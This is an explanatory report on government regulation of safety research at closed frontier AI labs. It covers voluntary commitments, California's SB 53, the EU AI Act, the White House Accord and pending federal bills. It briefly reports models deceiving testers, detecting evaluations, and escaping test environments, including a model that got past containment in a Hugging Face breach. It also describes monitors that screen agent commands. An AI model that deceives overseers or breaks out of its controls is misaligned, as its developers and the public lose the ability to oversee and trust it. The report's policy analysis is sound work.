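# Government regulation of safety and alignment research inside closed frontier AI labs

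## What happens inside a closed lab, and what a government can require of it

Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are closed labs, meaning they keep much of their research and the weights of their best models private. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Laws usually define frontier developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

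These same companies do most of the research on keeping their models safe. Alignment research is work on making a model pursue what its developers intend and detecting when it does not. Safety research includes alignment research as well as tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring.

To test for dangerous abilities, a team might give a new model some server software with a security flaw, on machines with no internet connection, and count how often the model finds the flaw and breaks in. If the score is high enough, the company should add safeguards before going further. Deception is harder to study because a model may behave well whenever it seems to be observed. Researchers can set a task that has no honest solution, such as a programming exercise with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and then compare what the model did with what it reported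 doing. Companies also monitor models already in use, for example by having a second AI system read the commands that a coding agent runs and pass suspicious ones to staff.

Some of the models that most need watching are never released to customers. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build the next AI systems, makes the period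 before release matter more than it would for an ordinary product. A fault in a model that helps train its successor could carry over before anyone outside the company has used either one.

### Why outsiders see so little

A closed lab decides which tests to run, which results to publish and when. The public mostly gets three kinds of document, all written by the lab itself. A safety framework explains how the lab measures severe risks and what it will do when they reach specified levels. A system card describes a particular model's abilities and risks and the tests run on it. Some labs also issue a risk report, which covers the overall risk from all their models, including those used only internally.

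Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, academics run experiments on it, and rivals compare it with their own. Internal use produces no such information, and Kwon and Casper argue that governments therefore cannot reliably establish which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. California's legislature reached a milder version of the same conclusion, finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

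Some of the secrecy is justified. An exact account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of what a monitoring system fails to catch, would help malicious readers. SB 53 therefore allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. But outsiders have little way to tell whether a redaction was made because the information is dangerous or because it would embarrass the lab.

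### From a pledge to a direct order

Governments have tried or proposed seven kinds of requirement, which differ in how far they reach into the company.

The lightest tool is a pledge, or voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces directly. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promised internal and external security testing before release. Sixteen companies went further in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds. The wording of that promise is stronger than anything SB 53 demands, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

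The next kind of requirement is a duty to publish. The state compels disclosure but leaves most of the content to the company, on the theory that the company has the expertise and the state lacks the evidence to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting developers design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies a way to check the claims. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

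If a law required only publication, a company could publish one thing and do another. SB 53 also requires compliance, so a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that promises a certain test and then skips it breaks the law, even though the law itself never required that test. But the company may change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

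Under a supervised risk process, a public authority has a continuing role in how the company assesses and reduces risk. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. Among other duties, developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines this requirement.

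Outside inspection is done by someone other than the developer. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests models or reviews a company's claims about risk; an embedded evaluator does the same work from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing, but the House version of the bill does not include one, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI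 Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), would place government evaluators inside the companies.

A power to stop a model can take more than one form. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. The Trump administration did something close to this in June 2026 without a frontier AI statute, when it in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

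The most forceful requirement is a direct order on how much safety research to do or how fast to build. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with pace. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

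The ranking is rough because it combines how intrusive a measure is with how strongly it binds, and a measure can be intrusive without being binding. In September 2026, for example, President Trump and six companies signed an accord under which each company is to engage an independent external auditor. This is a fairly intrusive step, but the accord is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

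### Inputs and outputs

A government can regulate the inputs to research (staff, money, computing time, the choice of questions and the pace of work) or its outputs (test results, frameworks, incident reports and logs). For example, it could regulate an input by ordering a lab to spend a fifth of its computing time on alignment, or an output by ordering the lab to hand over the results of every deception test.

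Almost all the requirements in enacted law concern outputs. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around its overseers. California does not prescribe a number of researchers, a budget or a share of computing for any of them. The duties that Kwon and Casper compare across SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules also concern outputs: summaries, reviews, reassessments and incident reports. No enacted law appears to require a set amount of alignment research. The 10^26 threshold measures an input, but it only determines which developers the law covers.

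The pledges come closer to covering inputs than the statutes do. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their commitments, and the White House signatories promised to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy. Neither text includes a figure, so a breach would be hard to prove.

In practice, input rules and output rules overlap. A lab that has to review its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house needs people to make those assessments, so an output rule may increase an input without mentioning it. ARI wants developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far they have automated their own research, which would be an output rule about the research process itself. The pacing clause of the SAFE AI Act is the closest thing now before Congress to direct control of inputs, but it would limit building rather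 than set a minimum for safety research. A company could comply while doing no more alignment work than before.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Political support for regulating frontier AI has shifted more than once. In 2023 OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models, but the US government later came to oppose state attempts at regulation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Activity picked up again around the start of June 2026, with an Illinois safety bill, a White House order on AI security and a draft federal bill all coming within a few weeks of each other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft bill, the Great American AI Act, included three years of preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*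 (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make pledges at the White House | White House |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
| 10 July 2025 | EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Kwon and Casper |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act duties on general-purpose models take effect | Kwon and Casper |
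| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | State of California |
| 29 September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act enters Congress | Kwon and Casper |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Kwon and Casper |
| By early June 2026 | Illinois legislature passes a frontier safety bill | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Early June 2026 | Trump orders voluntary federal reviews of new models | Roll Call |
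| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft appears | Roll Call |
| June 2026 | Administration restricts Mythos-class models | ARI |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Ripon Advance |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Office of Congressman Ted Lieu |
| 24 July 2026 | Massachusetts Senate votes for independent evaluation | Mendelsohn |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Rugaber and colleagues |
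| 19 November 2026 | Three House members outline the SAFE AI Act | Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs |

Congress has moved slowly by comparison. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Draft text of the SAFE AI Act followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. That same week, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that neither these two bills nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. Meanwhile, the accord's first deadlines were set. The six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, although Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes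 that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Four positions have formed around these measures. Some people would rely on companies' voluntary commitments, at least for now. Others want binding duties on how companies manage and disclose risk. The American states pursue these duties mainly through publication, and the European Union through a supervised process. A third group wants outside evaluators, backed by a government power to block models. The most interventionist group wants governments to order safety research directly or limit the pace of development.

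The disagreement over regulating closed labs involves three questions of fact. The first is whether voluntary commitments change what labs do. If they do, much of the case for compulsion weakens. The second is whether a regulator can see what happens inside a lab, since the power to block a model is of little use if the regulator doesn't know the model exists. The third is whether legal duties change the research or only the paperwork.

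## The case for voluntary commitments

One argument for leaving internal safety research to the companies is that few others can do it. Finding out why a model deceives its testers requires the model's weights, its training records, a great deal of computing time and colleagues who have watched earlier models fail. A few firms hold nearly all of these resources. Officials who required specific experiments would be guessing, because specialists themselves disagree about what to measure. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

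Much of this is true, though part of the gap in expertise exists because companies let few outsiders in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes "deep, secure access to non-public information" part of its definition of an audit for this reason. Expertise also doesn't determine who makes the final decisions inside a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the Accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the company already had people with the relevant knowledge, but executives overruled them.

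Companies can also adopt voluntary commitments faster than governments can pass laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The slow progress of AI bills in Congress supports this comparison, while the Accord took one White House meeting. But Amodei sees the mismatch as a reason for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Companies can also weaken voluntary commitments as quickly as they can strengthen them.

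A law could also lock in a bad test. If a legislature had decided in 2024 that every lab must run a particular set of questions about pathogens, labs would have to keep running it, and keep staff for it, long after researchers had found something better, and a pass would give false reassurance. The science is weak enough to make this a real danger. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That is a good reason to keep named tests out of statutes but a much weaker reason to have no statute, since a law can, like SB 53, let developers choose their tests and then hold them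 to that choice. Bad methods are also a problem for anyone who proposes to rely on a lab's own assurances, because the lab is using the same methods.

### The race to the top

Amodei has given the fullest account of why companies might improve without compulsion. He calls this a "race to the top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes as making AI companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how it works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and a researcher with several job offers picks Anthropic for that reason. Amodei then asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail", he writes, a few such conversations make those companies much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure, and rivals can copy any safety method that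 Anthropic publishes.

He gave two examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. The first was constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles and also lets a company tell legislators what those principles are. The second was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude for about six months, because the company was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race.

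The spread of safety frameworks fits the theory. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one by March 2025. By then, however, sixteen companies had promised governments at the Seoul summit to publish one, and four more had since joined them. It is hard to say how much of the spread came from competition for staff and how much from government requests.

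The delay of Claude is a weaker example of voluntary restraint than it looks, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, though being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence about recruits is also his own recollection of events at rival firms, whose managers may remember them differently.

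Reputation can spread voluntary safety practices between labs only if outsiders notice them, which is harder for research inside closed labs. A job candidate can prefer a lab that publishes a risk report, but unless somebody talks, the candidate won't know that one lab ran a deception experiment on an internal model and a rival didn't. Visible practices are therefore the most likely to spread this way.

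Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of how far a company will go alone. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model can help to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Still, the shorter wait suggests that even a company convinced that a wait is needed will not accept the full delay while its competitors accept none. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

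### China and the newcomers

The Trump administration's main argument against binding rules is that the United States would lose its lead in AI. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits that lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because officials feared the draft would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review of a new model from 90 days to 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two versions as nearly identical, so the concern about competitiveness seems to have changed the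 length of the review more than its design.

Many people who favour regulation accept the premise. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he rejects a general pause partly for that reason. The question is how much a given rule would slow a lab down. A compulsory three-month wait before using a new model is a real handicap if a Chinese lab does not wait. Having to publish a framework or let an auditor read test results takes some staff time but probably causes very little delay. A few duties would help in the race, such as a duty to protect unreleased weights, because a lab loses its lead if they are stolen. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, recall warnings from senior American officials that China may try to steal leading companies' models.

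Voluntary commitments can include companies in other countries, an advantage that supporters could emphasize more. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer that Congress would struggle to regulate, signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Google.

Regulatory capture is the other political objection. A company with billions in revenue can hire lawyers and testers to meet almost any rule, and can lend officials the experts who draft it. A start-up can do neither, so rules meant to restrain the largest labs may protect them from competition. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture when it argues for regulation. Legislators can reduce the problem with thresholds, as California did by reserving SB 53's heaviest duties for the developers with the most revenue.

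Voluntary rules can still favour incumbents, as the federal scheme for testing new models shows. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials briefed only a handful of companies on the scheme, and that smaller labs fear customers will move to "government-approved" models from the big ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish the text. A bill in Congress may also favour incumbents, but newcomers can read it and object.

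### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the White House commitments of July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight promises:

1. to have staff and outsiders attack models in search of faults, a practice called red-teaming;
2. to share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. to protect unreleased weights;
4. to encourage outsiders to report flaws;
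5. to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems";
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The seventh commitment is the one about safety research. It specifically names bias, discrimination and privacy, and the accompanying text adds a general pledge to "advancing AI safety research". A company could devote all of this research to biased outputs and never study whether its models deceive their overseers.

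Ee and O'Brien find other gaps. The promises cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out every model already on sale. The companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect release decisions, or whether outside experts would see the final version of a model or an earlier one that might still change. However, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement, faster than most legislatures could have created one.

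At Seoul in May 2024, the signatories adopted all eight items as "current best practices" and added a system for managing severe risks, built around thresholds above which they would hold a model back. The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments calls for assessing these risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which covers the period when a model exists only inside the company. It also says that home governments should have input on the thresholds "as appropriate", and that signatories should share information too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as those governments.

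One Seoul commitment comes closer to a duty to do safety research than anything on the 2023 list. The companies promised to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to assess risks, define thresholds and judge whether their safeguards work. A lab that stopped such research altogether would plainly break this promise, but one that did a little probably would not. The signatories also choose their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether the remaining risk falls below them. They may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

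### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a short document headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed all three pledges. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first two but not the third.

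The companies agreed to set up "four layers of controls and audits". Under the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that phrase with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached systems beyond their test environments. The Seoul text contains nothing as specific about models gaining unintended access to systems, and it does not mention alignment. To that extent, the Accord supports the claim that pledges can keep up with events.

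It is less clear that this layer involves any new practices. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that the top labs already had controls of this kind. Those controls had not always worked. The OpenAI model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

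The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure faults get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing. Both have to determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. If a lab intends to check one in a thousand of its coding agents' actions and does so, its controls are operating as intended. An auditor might well object that this is far too few, but the Accord gives no standard to cite. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

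The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. This may be the most useful layer for safety researchers inside a lab, since it lets them bypass an executive who ignores a warning. Its usefulness will vary by company. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who oppose him risk losing their seats.

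The Accord contains no dates or penalties. The December deadline for hiring auditors came later. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore show a critical audit to the board committee and no one else.

Trump called the document "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start". The text is consistent with both views, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time and gives an assurance that the companies will carry them out regardless. Anyone who later wants to turn the four layers into a statute can cite the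 six signatures in support.

### Federal testing before release

Voluntary agreements have given the American government access to models before their public release, which no federal statute has done. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate new systems before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports more than 40 completed assessments, including some of unreleased systems. Developers sometimes provide a version with reduced safeguards so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. Good testing needs this kind of cooperation, and supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly cite it, although a company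 can end it at any time.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a second channel. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order expressly says that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

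The scheme does not require labs to do alignment research or to show the government any they have done. The benchmark measures cyber capability, so a model could score low on it and still mislead its developers.

The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October. The outcome of the August meeting with the companies is also a little uncertain. Nolan reports that attendees agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements.

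By Nolan's account, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, which would mean a lab could use a model internally for months before the government reviewed it. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on access by the company's own employees. A voluntary scheme might therefore restrict internal use during that period more tightly than any American statute does. It is unclear whether companies will accept those restrictions.

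Some observers doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but built on significant institutional machinery, and Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in the same month as the order, so developers may not feel free to decline an invitation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. His complaint is a problem for the first of the four camps in this debate, because informal pressure can constrain a company as much as a law does, but without a written rule or a clear way to appeal.

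### Britain's international route

Britain has put international principles ahead of a domestic AI bill. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript posted by the MP who questioned him, records him reading from a letter just received from the AI Security Institute. It warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this appears to be speeding up development. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety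 checks. There is some logic in seeking an international agreement first, because most frontier developers have their headquarters outside Britain, and a compact through the G20, which includes the United States and China, could ease the fear that a country which regulates first falls behind. But the compact would not arrive until 2027 at the earliest, and it would bind no lab until a government wrote it into law or a company chose to follow it.

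## The case for compulsory disclosure: the American state laws

A company that signed the White House Accord could stop honouring it without breaking any law. But California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the states can fine those that don't. Each developer still decides most of what it commits to in its framework.

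### Why begin with disclosure

The argument for this arrangement starts from how little governments know. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the following June, described existing model evaluations as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. Models could also often detect that they were being tested. A legislator in 2025 would therefore have struggled to find a particular test good enough to require by law.

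Waiting for better science is risky too. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late for rules to help. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A state can act before a disaster, just as people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Disclosure is attractive because it produces some of the missing evidence. If every large lab has to publish how it looks for a dangerous ability and what it found, outsiders can compare the methods, and a later law can require the best ones.

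The companies also tend to learn of a danger first. Bommasani and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and to oil companies, whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. They add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Their own evidence is a milder example. To show that risks had grown in the first half of 2025, they relied heavily on what the labs had chosen to publish, including Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's statement that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Without such disclosures, the state's experts would have had much less evidence.

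Courts can also enforce a published promise. Nobody has settled how much alignment research is enough, but a court can determine whether a lab followed its own framework. Courts already decide whether companies have misled people about their financial accounts or products, and they can do the same for AI labs without ruling on which safety methods work.

The argument for compulsion is that competition could lead labs to disclose less. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that without the law labs could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. The letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A lab may also report few problems because it did little to look for them, and the committee's staff write that the reports labs publish with their models vary so much in depth that they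 can create a false impression of which models are safer.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose motto was "trust but verify", wanted outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents alongside disclosure. California adopted some of these measures more fully than others.

### What California gave up

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take safety measures as well as publish information. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, before training began a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against critical harm. The developer would also have had to assess the model before release, and could not have released one that posed an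 unreasonable risk.

Developers would have had to hire auditors, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set standards for those auditors and issued guidance. The Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had duties, including checking whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

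Newsom wrote in his veto message that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

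Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as still a whistleblower bill when the state Senate passed it on 28 May 2025. The expert report came out three weeks later, and the final bill adopted many of its ideas on disclosure. It left out the earlier bill's board, release ban, shutdown requirement and checks on computing customers. But it did little about Newsom's first complaint, since it kept the 10^26 threshold and applied its main duties only to companies with high revenues.

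Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced public disclosure of the risks from internal models with a confidential summary. Removing the audits was probably the most serious change, because they were the main means of verification in a law inspired by "trust but verify". The committee's staff called the amended bill "very light-touch".

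### SB 53 step by step

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The Act covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold, so the law can apply long before the company has anything to sell. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The $500 million revenue test for large developers is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

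Business groups objected that a small firm can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The California report partly supported them, as it had warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. In response, the Act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year from 1 January 2027 and recommend whether to change them, although only the Legislature can do so.

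Only large developers need a framework. It has to cover capability thresholds, the security of weights, the risks of internal use, and how the company reduces catastrophic risks, responds to incidents and uses outside assessors. It also has to cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", a phrase the Act does not define. The framework only has to describe the company's approach, so a lab that hardly uses outside assessors can comply by saying so. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

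Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer need only list the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to get in touch. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. But the duty begins only when a developer releases a model to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need a report.

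Under the Act, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. The public cannot obtain them under the state's open-records law. Business groups thought even confidential disclosure went too far, because a store of such documents would attract hackers and foreign governments.

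**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
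- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The fourth item matters most for alignment research because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It sensibly excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, since a lab would otherwise have to report its own successful experiments. The other three items are narrow. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item until someone was killed or injured as a result. A model that broke into another company's servers and did modest damage would count only if it had also deceived its own developer.

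No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not mislead about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer that redacts a document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute reaches court.

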